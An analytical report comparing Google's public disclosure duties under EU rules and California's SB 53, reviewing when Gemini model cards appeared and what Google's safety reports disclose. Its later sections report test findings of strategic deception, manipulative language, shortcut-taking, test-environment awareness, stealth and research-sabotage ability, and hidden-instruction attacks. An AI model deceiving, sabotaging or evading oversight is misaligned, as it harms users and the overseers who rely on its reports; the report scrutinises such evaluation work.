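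The EU's penalties are much heavier than California's. A provider that fails to publish the required summary of its training content can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum fine would be €3 billion.

### The Code of Practice and public reports on risk

The EU's nearest equivalent to California's public risk summary is in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), which Google signed. Signatories commit to publishing a summarised version of their safety framework and of each confidential Model Report, but only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks".

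The summary of a Model Report must describe, at a high level, the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment. The signatory may remove details if publishing them would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Unlike SB 53, the Code sets no date for publication.

A company that wanted to publish little could read the condition narrowly, arguing that the AI Office already receives the Model Report and can assess the risks itself, so publication is necessary only when outsiders have to act, for example to defend their computer systems against a new kind of attack. On a broader reading, public scrutiny is part of risk assessment, because independent researchers may find mistakes that the company and the AI Office have missed.

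The Code's introductory principles support the broader reading. Signatories recognise the importance of involving academics and civil society in understanding a model's effects, and agree to interpret the Code according to its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. But the signatory makes the first decision about what is necessary, and under the clause it doesn't have to explain publicly why it has published nothing. If Google releases a model without a public report, the condition is therefore a weak basis for accusing it of a breach.

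The rest of the Code adds little for ordinary readers. Signatories must publish contact details so that the AI Office and companies building on a model can request its technical documentation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. They must also publish their criteria for selecting the outside evaluators who get free access to a model after its release. The Code encourages but does not require them to publish the documentation itself, which covers matters such as computing and energy use.

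### The exemption for similarly safe models

A signatory does not have to publish a summarised Model Report for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. To use this exemption, Google would first need a reference model that it knows well and has no reasonable grounds to think poses unacceptable risks. That model must also either have been on the market before the safety chapter came out in July 2025 or have been through the Code's full risk assessment, with a Model Report delivered to the AI Office.

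Google would then have to compare the new model with the reference model for each systemic risk:

1. It must not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
2. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. There must be no known difference in design, capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that could reasonably lead to a material increase in risk.

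A new flagship will rarely qualify, because Google normally releases one to outperform its predecessors, but a smaller and cheaper model might. Google could compare it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, which was on the market early enough to serve as a reference even though it never had a Model Report. The second and third conditions are meant to prevent misuse of the exemption. Deep Think would have had difficulty qualifying for the exemption on CBRN risk, because it crossed an alert threshold that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not.

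The public may never see this comparison, because if Google relies on it, the justification goes in the confidential Model Report. SB 53 has no such exemption, so Google must publish a transparency report in California for a new frontier model even if the model is weaker than the last one.

### Different definitions of severe risk

The two sets of rules also cover different risks. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if the harm would come about in one of three specified ways, while the Code lists four systemic risks that every signatory must assess. These categories compare with the domains in Google's Framework as follows.

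| Google's domain | SB 53 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon | Enabling attacks or accidents |
| Cyber attacks | Attacks by a model without meaningful human oversight | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks |
| Harmful manipulation | Not listed | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers |
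| Machine-learning research and misalignment | A model evading the control of its developer or user | People losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model |

California's category for unsupervised conduct also includes acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, but its definition leaves out some of what Google tests. Google's critical capability level for cyber attacks concerns the help a model gives to attackers, who may be supervising it closely. On a strict reading, Google would not have to include the results of those tests, or of most manipulation tests, in a transparency report. It would still have to summarise the other steps it took under its Framework, which should at least show that it ran the tests.

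Neither definition covers everything a user might want to know about safety. A model could refuse harmless requests or treat groups of people unfairly without posing a catastrophic risk under SB 53. Signatories to the Code are to consider discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks, but these threats are not on the compulsory list.

### Checklist of public items

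The checklist applies to a new Gemini model that exceeds both the EU's and California's computing thresholds. New York's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, adds nothing to the list before it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Items 13 and 16 to 18 are standing duties that Google does not have to repeat for each release.

| No. | Public item | Source and deadline | Detail the rules demand |
|---|---|---|---|
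| 1 | Google's website address | SB 53, by deployment | The address |
| 2 | A way to contact Google | SB 53, by deployment | One channel that people can use |
| 3 | Release date | SB 53, by deployment | The date |
| 4 | Supported languages | SB 53, by deployment | A list |
| 5 | Kinds of output | SB 53, by deployment | A list |
| 6 | Intended uses | SB 53, by deployment | No minimum |
| 7 | Restrictions and conditions of use | SB 53, by deployment | Only those that apply generally |
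| 8 | Catastrophic-risk assessments | SB 53, by deployment | A summary of any length |
| 9 | Results of those assessments | SB 53, by deployment | A summary; no scores required |
| 10 | Part played by outside evaluators | SB 53, by deployment | A summary of how far they were involved; no names required |
| 11 | Other steps under the Framework | SB 53, by deployment | A summary of any length |
| 12 | Notice of any redactions | SB 53, with the redacted document | What kind of information is missing and why, as far as secrecy allows |
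| 13 | The safety framework | SB 53, at all times; within 30 days of a material change | Google's approach to ten listed topics, and a justification for each material change |
| 14 | Training-content summary | AI Act, by release on the EU market | High: a fixed template with named datasets and web domains |
| 15 | Summarised Model Report | Code of Practice, no date; only if necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, and not for similarly safe models | High-level descriptions of results and safeguards |
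| 16 | Summarised safety framework | Code of Practice, no date; only if necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk | No minimum |
| 17 | Contact details for documentation requests | Code of Practice, no separate date | The contact details |
| 18 | Criteria for selecting outside evaluators | Code of Practice, no separate date | The criteria; no names required |

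## How soon the documents appeared after each release

Since August 2025, Google has usually published a model card on the day it released the model. Its two latest flagships, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, are harder to judge, because Google gave them to selected cybersecurity companies before other customers could use them. The Argon card was on time if that early access doesn't count as a release. If it does, the card came 13 days late, compared with 22 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

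### Dates for nine models

In the table, first outside access is the earliest known day anyone outside Google could use the model. Broad release is the first day customers or the public could use it without Google selecting them. The last column gives the number of days from first outside access to the model card's publication.

| Model | First outside access | Broad release | Model card | Full safety report | Days to the card |
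|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | None (technical report dated 17 June 2025) | 22 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | November 2025 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | December 2025 | 17 December 2025 | None listed | 0 to 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | None listed | 0 to 18 |
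| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | None listed | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 | None listed | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | None listed | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 | 13 October 2026 | October 2026, probably the 13th | 13 (0 from broad release) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October to 1 November 2026 | 10 November 2026 | Not in Google's index on 5 November | No date established | At least 4 |

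"None listed" means that Google DeepMind's safety page lists no full safety report for the model. Before the Argon report came out, the page listed only the Gemini 3 Pro report.

Google printed a full date on its April 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its later cards give only a month. These include Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). A card marked "May 2026" could have come out on any of 31 days, which is longer than the 2025 delay.

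The exact days in the table therefore come from Google DeepMind's index of model cards. An index date may mark an update, so a card could have appeared before that date but should not have appeared after it. If the index date matches the release date, the card was on time, but a later index date doesn't prove that the card was late.

For three of the Flash models, a second source confirms that the model card has the same date as the release. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record the general availability of Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026 and of Gemini 3.6 Flash on 21 July. Google Cloud's product page *Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives 2 September as that model's release date.

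For Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro, only the month of release is certain, so the ranges in the table allow for a release as early as the first of the month. A gap of zero is more likely, given what Google did with the other models, but even the longest possible gap is shorter than 22 days.

A delay of a few weeks matters more now than it did in 2025 because Google replaces its models so quickly. Google's index dates the model card for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 13 August 2026. Google withdrew the model 56 days later, on 8 October, and began sending requests for it to 3.8 Flash, according to its API changelog. The technical report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came out at least 84 days after the public got access to that model. With a similar delay, a report on 3.7 Flash could have appeared only after the model was withdrawn.

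### The Gemini 3 Pro documents

Google put the Gemini 3 Pro card online too early. Someone who saved a copy noted that Google had published the card on its own server and then taken it down. The note is timed at 13:16 Central European Time (7:16 in New York) on 18 November 2025. Albergotti (2025), in *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3*, reported the release at 11:00 New York time, so the public could have seen the card, at least briefly, nearly four hours before that report.

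The mistake shows that Google had a card ready before the launch. Outsiders had no such evidence for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The date of the full safety report is less certain. Google published it in November 2025, between 0 and 12 days after the release. The model card links to the report, and the index gives 18 November, the day of the release, as the card's latest date. This suggests that both documents were online that day.

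However, the card may have changed since then. It now mentions tests of the model's Deep Think mode and describes their results as consistent with the "original" assessment. That wording suggests Google added the passage later without changing the date in the index, and it could have added the link at the same time. Same-day publication is likely but unproven. Even a 12-day gap would be a large improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

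The starting date is also in some doubt. Albergotti wrote that people had claimed before the launch to be "blown away by previews" of the model's capability. If any of them had used the model, outsiders had access before 18 November and the true gap is longer than zero. The table can include only early access that became public.

### How previews change the count

When Google releases a model in stages, its documentation can look late or early depending on which stage counts as the release. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest example. Google had tied its technical report on the series to general availability and dated it 17 June 2025. If general availability came on about that day, the model card of 16 April was two months early, the technical report was roughly on time, and there were no grounds in March for complaining that either was late.

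That count would not reflect how many people were already using the model. Fortune reported in April 2025 that Google was making Gemini 2.5 Pro widely available to American college students while still calling it a preview. Those students needed to know the model's limitations as much as anyone who started using it in June.

A model that never leaves preview may never get documentation. Google's index has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro. According to a footnote, Google released it "as an experimental model only". If documentation is due only when a model leaves the experimental stage, Google never had to publish any for this model.

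Another reason general availability is an unreliable starting point is that Google can apply the term to a model the general public cannot use. Google Cloud describes a version called Gemini 4 Argon Cyber Permissive as generally available "behind the Fairwind Program allowlist". The Fairwind Program gives vetted security organisations access to Google's models for defensive work, and only organisations on Google's list can use this version.

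### The staged release of Gemini 4 Argon

Kavukcuoglu announced Argon on 30 September 2026, saying it was "rolling out soon". According to The Indian Express, it was already rolling out to trusted cyber defenders in the Fairwind Program. Paying API customers and subscribers to the paid Google AI Ultra plan would get access next, followed by a wider rollout.

Google said it was going slowly with Argon because it was concerned that attackers could misuse the model's ability to find flaws in software, and because it wanted feedback from "early testers" while it worked on safeguards. It was also taking part in a voluntary US government process that gives officials access to models before release.

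Argon became generally available through the API on 13 October, the same date as its model card and Dragan and Popa's post on its safety. Google dated the full safety report only "October 2026", but it most likely came out that day too. If the month on the cover is right, the report was not yet out on 30 September.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, appears to count from the broad release, which makes the gap zero. In a post on 28 October, reproduced in The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon*, he wrote that Argon's release had been "just two weeks ago".

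Good arguments support his count. A model card is mainly for people who use the model or build on it, and paying customers had one on their first day. Google was also still changing the safeguards in early October, so a full report on 30 September might have described protections that it was about to replace.

But severe-risk results also matter to people who will never use the model. A hospital whose software has an undiscovered flaw has an interest in knowing, from the first day Argon is available outside Google, how good the model is at finding such flaws and who can use it. Google could have published a preliminary card and revised it two weeks later, since it states in its cards that it may revise them. It was already promoting Argon's capabilities and had announced record benchmark scores on 30 September.

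The first-access count is therefore the better test of whether the public was informed in time, but Argon's 13-day gap is less serious than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 22-day gap because only a vetted group was using Argon during that time, whereas anyone could use Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first-access count is also somewhat unfair to Argon, because Google announced its restricted stage. Google may have let outsiders try other models before release without announcing it, and those models would still have a zero in the table.

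### Whether the September access was a legal release

Whether Google deployed Argon on 30 September under SB 53 depends on why the defenders got access, and the public evidence points both ways:

- **For deployment:** Google presented Argon as a model for cyber defence and gave it to organisations that do that work. It restricted access because of the risk of misuse, which is a reason to choose customers carefully but does not turn them into evaluators.
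- **Against deployment:** Google called the recipients early testers and said it would use their feedback to improve the safeguards before it released the model more widely.

The case for counting this access as deployment is somewhat stronger, because a defender who uses Argon to find and repair flaws in its own systems is using it as Google intended. But SB 53 does not settle whose purpose counts if Google wants feedback and the defender wants a working tool, or how to treat access that begins as a test and continues as ordinary use.

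If the September access counted as deployment, Google owed a transparency report by 30 September. The later date on the model card would not by itself prove a violation, because Google could have met the duty with another document or with an earlier version of the card that it updated on 13 October.

Google's own Framework partly supports the earlier date of 30 September. It treats small private releases as external deployment, so California could cite it to argue that Google should have finished its severe-risk tests by then. California could not argue, however, that the Framework required a public report by that date.

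Under the AI Act, by contrast, a provider places a model on the market when it first makes the model available on the EU market. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The definition sets no minimum number of customers, so access for one European security company might be enough. If all the defenders were outside the EU, Google had probably not yet placed Argon on the EU market.

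The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Google could argue that the defenders were helping to finish the product, while a regulator could reply that they were using the product on real software, for the purpose Google had advertised. The Act does not specify when a limited trial becomes supply on the market.

The release date matters less in the EU than in California, at least for public documents. The EU requires only the training-content summary on the day a model reaches the market, so Google could have placed Argon on the EU market in September and published the model card and the full report in October without missing an EU deadline for either.

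### Carbon and Neon

Google used the same staged approach two weeks after Argon's broad release. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the next flagship on 28 October. Pichai said some trusted cyber defenders would get access "starting this week", which puts their first day between 28 October and 1 November. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the broad release to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November. The restricted stage lasted between 9 and 13 days.

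Google's index had no card for Carbon when the company updated it on 5 November, at least four days after the defenders were due to start. Pichai had already announced Carbon's scores of 88.2% on a test of finding vulnerabilities and 54.8% on a test of exploiting them. The index was updated too early to show whether a card came out with the broad release five days later. Google has now released two flagships in a row in stages, so the dispute over the starting date is unlikely to end with Argon.

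A developer can also reverse the order by releasing the main model broadly before giving vetted users a specialised version. *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon for coding and science tasks* (2026), by the news site Mediasat, reports that Google began releasing Neon, a cheaper model than Carbon, to developers and subscribers on 18 November. A separate version for cybersecurity was to reach vetted professionals over the following days. First access and broad release therefore fall on the same day for the main model, so its card can be due on only one date. The cyber version could still need its own documents if it behaves differently.

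### Before and after each legal date

The cards fall into four legal periods. Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August 2025, in the first period, and Google's index lists the model's card under the same date.

| Period | Model cards |
|---|---|
| Before the EU duties (to 1 August 2025) | 2.5 Pro after 22 days; 2.5 Deep Think on the same day |
| EU duties only (2 August to 31 December 2025) | 3 Pro on the same day; 3 Flash within 16 days |
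| EU duties and SB 53 (1 January to 1 August 2026) | 3.1 Pro within 18 days; 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash on the same day |
| EU enforcement as well (from 2 August 2026) | 3.8 Flash on the same day; Argon after 13 days or on the same day; Carbon after at least 4 days from first access |

Google published a model card on release day at least once before either law applied to its new models. Publication did not get visibly faster when SB 53 took effect or when the Commission gained its enforcement powers, partly because same-day publication left little room for improvement. Since 2025, the only clear gaps between first access to a model and publication have been in the last period, when Google faced the most legal pressure. These gaps reflect Google's new practice of giving flagship models to cyber defenders first.

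There are very few cases. Only two models came before the first legal date, and only one of their cards was late. The missing card for Gemini 2.0 Pro suggests that the delay in 2025 was part of a wider habit, but it is only one more example. There is even less evidence for full safety reports. One is dated only to the month of release, and the delay for another depends on the starting date.

The smaller models also make the recent record look better. Of the four models in the main table with a confirmed gap of zero, three are Flash models, which Google released to all customers at once. For the flagships, the gaps between first access and the card's publication are 22, 0, somewhere from 0 to 18, 13, and at least 4 days. Google has not repeated the delay of 2025, but it has not always published a flagship's card by the first day outsiders could use the model.

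## What the full safety reports disclose

Google's full safety reports contain much more than the law requires. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google explains how it tested for each severe risk and what it and outside testers found. The April 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro included no such results. The Gemini 4 Argon report adds assessments of AI research automation, loss of control and alignment. But Google leaves out information that readers need to check its conclusions, such as the score at which a result would be alarming.

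Those gaps matter more for Argon than for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released after concluding that it had reached no critical capability level. Google could not give the same assurance about Argon, so the case for releasing it depends on its safeguards.

### Scores against the legal checklist

The item numbers below come from the checklist of public items. The scores measure what the reports contain, not legal compliance, because neither the EU's duties for general-purpose models nor SB 53 applied in April 2025, and SB 53 was still not in force when Gemini 3 Pro came out. The table omits the standing duties (items 13 and 16 to 18) because they concern the company rather than a particular model.

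| Item | April 2025 card | Gemini 3 Pro report | Gemini 4 Argon report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7. Basic facts | Intended uses | Left to the model card | Intended uses and availability are in the model card |
| 8. Severe-risk assessments | One line | Yes, for each domain | Yes, for each domain |
| 9. Results | No | Yes | Yes |
| 10. Part played by outsiders | One mention, added on 28 April | Yes, with findings | Yes, in separate sections |
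| 11. Other steps under the Framework | No | Yes | Yes |
| 14. Training-content summary | Not yet due | Separate document, dated 2026 | Not part of the report |
| 15. Summarised Model Report | No | Yes, judging by content | Yes, judging by content |

Item 12, the notice of redactions, applies only if Google removes text. The Gemini 3 Pro report has no marked redactions.

The improvement since April 2025 is in the risk summaries (items 8 to 11). The Gemini 3 Pro report does not list languages, a contact channel or intended uses, but SB 53 would let Google put those in the model card.

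Both full reports include everything the checklist requires on severe risks, so the checklist doesn't distinguish between them. Far less detail would also meet its requirements, such as a single sentence for item 9.

Before its first full safety report, Google was in the middle of the field in how much it disclosed about biological and chemical tests, and at least one competitor had published more detail. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded what seven developers had published about these tests by July 2025. It rated Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro as having a "moderate level of detail". Anthropic, which described more than ten evaluations over 16 pages, got a "high" rating for Claude 4 Opus, while the Chinese company DeepSeek had published no such evaluations for its R1 model.

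### The threat models for Gemini 3 Pro

Google begins the Gemini 3 Pro report with threat models, which describe how a model could contribute to severe harm. They determine what the tests need to measure.

The cyber risk model is the most concrete. Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyber attacks of the past 15 years, including ransomware, state espionage and worms. For each attack, one or two experts estimated what every stage had cost the attackers and how much of the work AI could foreseeably take over. Google then judged an AI model by how much it would reduce the cost of such an attack.

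For CBRN risks, Google used published research, case studies and expert surveys to look for scenarios in which the model could give an attacker meaningful help. It calls its estimates of the resulting harm highly uncertain and publishes neither the estimates nor the scenarios. Withholding the scenarios is reasonable, since a list of the most promising ways to build a weapon would help attackers. Google also omits its cyber cost estimates, though these seem less dangerous to publish, at least as averages.

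The other threat models are looser. For manipulation, Google distinguishes harm to a person's ability to decide freely from harm that results from the decision. Its critical level covers only the second kind, so a model that manipulated people without severe consequences would not reach it. For AI research, Google had no history to draw on, so it set the levels by judgement instead of trying to quantify the risk.

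### What the tests found

| Domain | Main test | Result for Gemini 3 Pro | Important detail left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Expert questioning, compared with what a web search provides | Accurate and occasionally actionable answers, but little new or complete | The attack scenarios |
| Cyber | 12 hard challenges and 13 simulated attacks | 11 of 12; 0 of 13 | How far the model got in the 13 |
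| Harmful manipulation | A study of 610 people in the UK | More persuasive than flashcards on most measures | The alert threshold |
| Machine-learning research | Five engineering tasks | About double the Gemini 2.5 models' scores on two tasks, similar on the rest | The alert threshold |
| Misalignment | 11 tests of situational awareness and 4 of stealth | 3 of 11; 1 of 4 | Why there were no longer 5 stealth tests |

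Google concluded that the model had reached no critical capability level in any domain. It had crossed only the cyber alert threshold.

In the cyber tests, Google counted a challenge as solved if any of 75 attempts succeeded. A model that succeeded on average once in 50 attempts would have a 78% chance of getting credit for the challenge. This is a sensible way to look for danger, because an attacker can also try again, but a score of 11 out of 12 does not mean that the model succeeds in 92% of its attempts.

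The model used an unintended shortcut in two of the 11 challenges it solved. Google's experts counted both because they judged that it could probably have solved them without the shortcut. Excluding them would lower the score to 9, still well above the Gemini 2.5 models' score of 6.

Google's conclusion that the model was below the critical level relies heavily on the 13 simulated attacks, the tests it published the least about. It calls the results preliminary and reports only that the model completed none of the attacks from start to finish. This doesn't distinguish a model that failed at the first stage from one that failed at the last, which would be much closer to the critical level.

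In the manipulation study, 421 people talked to a chatbot that Google had instructed to persuade them and supplied with manipulative techniques. Another 189 read flashcards with common arguments. Google measured how far participants' opinions moved and whether they would donate to a related cause or sign a petition. It found no statistically significant difference between Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5 Pro, but this doesn't show that they were equally persuasive. It is unclear whether 421 is the number of people per model or the total for both, which affects how small a difference the study could have detected.

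Google did report that, in a related test, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative language more often than 2.5 Pro, even when Google had asked it only to help someone reach a decision. Google saw no evidence that this made the model more effective, but didn't say how often the model used such language.

Google tested the model's ability to do machine-learning research on five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a published set of problems that each take a human engineer several hours. It left out the two that need internet access. The model had 16 two-hour attempts at each task. Google reports that the overall score was substantially below the alert threshold but does not state the threshold.

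### Thresholds and comparisons with older models

Google does not state a numerical alert threshold for any domain in the text of the report. The cyber threshold can be roughly inferred, because Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed it by solving 6 of the 12 hard challenges. The other domains offer no such clue, so "substantially below" could describe a model several generations from the threshold or one that might reach it with the next release.

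Gemini 3 Pro's scores in the cyber tests are also difficult to compare with those of older models because, as Google warns in an appendix, it had more tools and longer step limits. Google also says there that it increased the number of attempts for newer models, but its own figures show a decrease, from 200 attempts at each challenge for 2.5 Flash and 100 for 2.5 Pro to 75 for Gemini 3 Pro. Google gives the step limit for the older models (40) but not for Gemini 3 Pro.

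Google refers to five stealth tests in its threat model but only four in its account of the method, and it reports results for four. Gemini 3 Pro passed one of the four, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed two of five in June 2025. Readers can't be sure that this is a decline without knowing which test Google dropped and why.

None of this overturns Google's conclusions, and Gemini 3 Pro's smaller number of attempts would, if anything, have lowered its score. But an outside reviewer would probably have caught discrepancies like these.

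All these results are also reliable only if the model was trying to perform well. Google checked transcripts for signs that the model had deliberately underperformed to appear less dangerous. It found cases in which Gemini 3 Pro recognised that it was in an artificial environment, but found no deliberate underperformance.

### Who tested Gemini 3 Pro from outside

Outside groups tested the model in every domain, using their own methods. Google summarises their findings:

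- **Chemical and biological risks:** the model could save time for people with technical training. It gave less trained people little help and sometimes hindered them.
- **Radiological and nuclear risks:** the testers rated the potential for misuse "moderate", the second-lowest grade on a four-step scale.
- **Cyber attacks:** the model was faster than people at some well-defined tasks but struggled with hard ones.
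- **Manipulation and extremism:** about 75,000 prompts produced a low rate of overtly harmful answers. Google does not give the rate.
- **Sabotage of AI research:** the model was better at this than earlier Gemini models, but did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage.
- **Deception:** the model showed "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances".

The deception finding is the most uncomfortable in the report, and Google deserves credit for publishing it. Google's experts accepted that users might encounter such behaviour in rare situations, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth or at understanding its own situation. That argument works only while models remain weak in both areas, and Google was less sure that they were by the time it assessed Argon.

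Google does not disclose the names or number of these testers, and writes "third party evaluator(s)" throughout. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that if the testers were known, they could confirm the basic facts and say whether they had serious concerns, and he saw no reason they couldn't do so at the time of release. The AI Agent Index, a database of AI agents hosted at MIT, records that Google likewise mentioned outside involvement in testing the Gemini app without naming those involved.

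Google makes one exception by naming Panoplia Laboratories, which ran a randomised trial to test whether language models help novices with laboratory work relevant to a biological threat. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated the trial and paid for part of it. Google cites the trial as part of its evidence that Gemini 3 Pro would not help an attacker enough to cause severe harm. But the participants used Gemini 2.5 Pro, not Gemini 3 Pro. The results were also still preliminary, and Google publishes no figures from them.

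The outside groups also tested a "similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro, not the final one. Google used the same earlier version for its full CBRN tests and its misalignment tests. The figures for cyber attacks, manipulation and machine-learning research come from tests of the final version. Google says that its capability tests found no material difference between the two versions, and that it ran some extra CBRN tests on the final version as a precaution.

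Testing an earlier version is reasonable, since thorough outside testing takes time and developers keep adjusting a model until shortly before release. But Google doesn't identify the earlier version or describe what changed, so readers have to trust its judgement that the difference was immaterial. Google's version names have caused confusion before. In a footnote to the revised April card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Google explained that it had renamed the model it first called "Preview" to "Experimental (03-25)".

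### Why Google released Gemini 3 Pro

Google's short justification for the release is that the model had reached no critical capability level, that such a model is acceptable to deploy under the Framework, and that the launch had passed Google's internal approval process. Google does not say who made the decision or whether anyone disagreed.

Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines safety documents from four companies, including the Gemini 3 Pro report. He argues that an outside reader should be able to trace a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards, and then to the remaining risk. If any of these connections is missing, the reader gets only a summary of the company's judgement.

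The Gemini 3 Pro report meets the first part of that standard fairly well. A reader can follow the reasoning from the cyber scores to the claim that the model was above the alert threshold but below the critical level. Going beyond that reasoning is harder. Google describes its safeguards in about two pages. Under Google's rules, the model may explain defensive programming or analyse a publicly known vulnerability, but it should refuse to give concrete help with an attack.

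Google says the cyber safeguards substantially reduce the risk. It also says that people inside and outside the company keep trying to defeat them, but it does not publish the results of those attempts or estimate the remaining risk. These omissions are tolerable for a model that Google considers too weak to cause severe harm even without safeguards, but they would be serious for a stronger model.

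### What the Argon report adds

The report on Argon covers the same domains as its predecessor at greater length, and some new subjects.

| Subject | Gemini 3 Pro report | Gemini 4 Argon report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability levels | Critical levels | Critical and tracked levels |
| Outside testing | Short passages on each domain | An overview, and sections on CBRN, cyber and manipulation |
| Safeguards against misuse | Described, without test results | Also tested for coverage and for resistance to attack |
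| AI research | Scores on five tasks | Also an assessment of automation inside Google DeepMind |
| Loss of control | Tests of stealth and situational awareness | Also an assessment of the overall risk |
| Alignment | Outside tests for deception | Also Google's own separate assessment |

The assessment of AI research is an addition that also changes Google's method. Google defines its acceleration level by whether a model has sped up AI development. For Gemini 3 Pro, it assessed this indirectly, reasoning that the model was unlikely to be speeding up research because it did poorly on RE-Bench. For Argon, it also looked at work within the company. Google's main reported findings are that there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and that some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved.

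This is closer to what the critical level is supposed to measure, but it is harder for outsiders to check. Outsiders with enough computing power could run a model on a published benchmark, but they can't see how Google's researchers spend their time.

The loss-of-control assessment takes up 11 pages, three of which set out its key assumptions, giving critics specific claims to dispute. The alignment assessment covers cheating, specification gaming (satisfying the wording of a task while defeating its purpose) and overreach, which Zvi explains as pressing ahead with tasks that the model cannot do.

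Several other sections deal with monitoring and oversight. Their titles include "AI Control", "Monitoring and Prevention" and "Post-Launch Monitoring and Account Enforcement". A section on trusted access covers the Fairwind Program.

### The levels Google could not rule out

The most important finding about Argon is in the executive summary, which Zvi quotes. Google could not "rule out the unmitigated model approaching several significant capability thresholds". It names three:

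- the critical capability level for cyber attacks;
- the critical capability level for CBRN risks, in relation to biological information;
- the tracked capability level for stealth and situational awareness, which marks a potential to undermine or evade human oversight.

The word "approaching" in the executive summary makes the finding ambiguous. The Framework uses "cannot rule out" for a model that may have reached a level, but the summary, taken literally, says only that Argon may be getting close. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already come close in cyber more than a year earlier, when it crossed the alert threshold. Zvi found the report's table of thresholds "very sloppy and confusing".

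The stronger reading fits the rest of the evidence better. Google describes a significant step up in capability, says it added safeguards in response, and initially restricted access to the model. There is also evidence from outside the tests. According to The Indian Express, Google said Argon had found a flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide that exposed sensitive personal information, and that other leading models had missed it. It seems safest to treat Argon as possibly having reached the critical levels in cyber and biology, though Google has not said that it did.

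The word "unmitigated" is just as important, because it means the finding is about Argon without its safeguards. Google released the model because it believed that the safeguards reduced the risk enough, which is a different kind of argument from the one it had made for Gemini 3 Pro. Readers needed to know what Gemini 3 Pro could do to judge its release, but for Argon they also need to know how well the safeguards work.

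Google had dismissed the risk of severe harm from Gemini 3 Pro's deceptive behaviour because the model lacked stealth and situational awareness. The stealth result makes that argument harder to rely on for Argon, which is a good reason for the new report to have its own assessments of alignment and loss of control.

### Whether the criticisms hold up

Zvi welcomed the length of the Argon report and thought the model did relatively well on everyday safety measures, but he was frustrated because he felt Google often focused on the wrong details.

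The page counts partly support him. The report spends about 15 pages on harmful manipulation, which is not among the three thresholds Google named in the executive summary. It spends about seven on cyber attacks, and roughly two of those assess the critical capability level itself. Length is a crude measure, and the report also covers cyber safeguards elsewhere, but the balance is still odd for a model that Google first released only to cyber defenders.

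Zvi often could not tell what a score meant. For example, Google says in the model card that the results of adversarial testing "satisfied required launch thresholds", but readers who don't know the thresholds can't tell how well the model did. Relative improvements are also hard to interpret without a baseline. By Zvi's account, Argon's hallucination rate fell by more than two thirds, which could mean a fall from 30% to 9% or from 3% to 0.9%. Google's April 2025 card had the same problem.

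This criticism does not always apply. The report has a section on how Google grades the severity of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Google has also published an absolute score for Argon on an outside benchmark. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports that 0.7% of attacks succeeded against Argon in a test by the security company Gray Swan. The attacks hid malicious instructions in material the model had to read. But Google returned to relative figures for Argon's successor, Carbon, such as a 26% reduction in actions beyond the scope of a task.

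Zvi accuses Google of comparing Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash in some tests and Gemini 3.1 Pro in others so that Argon always scores better. He considers the results on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the clearest case. The comparison model does change between tests. Zvi reports that Google uses 3.1 Pro for forbidden content, while the executive summary uses 3.8 Flash for resistance to hidden instructions.

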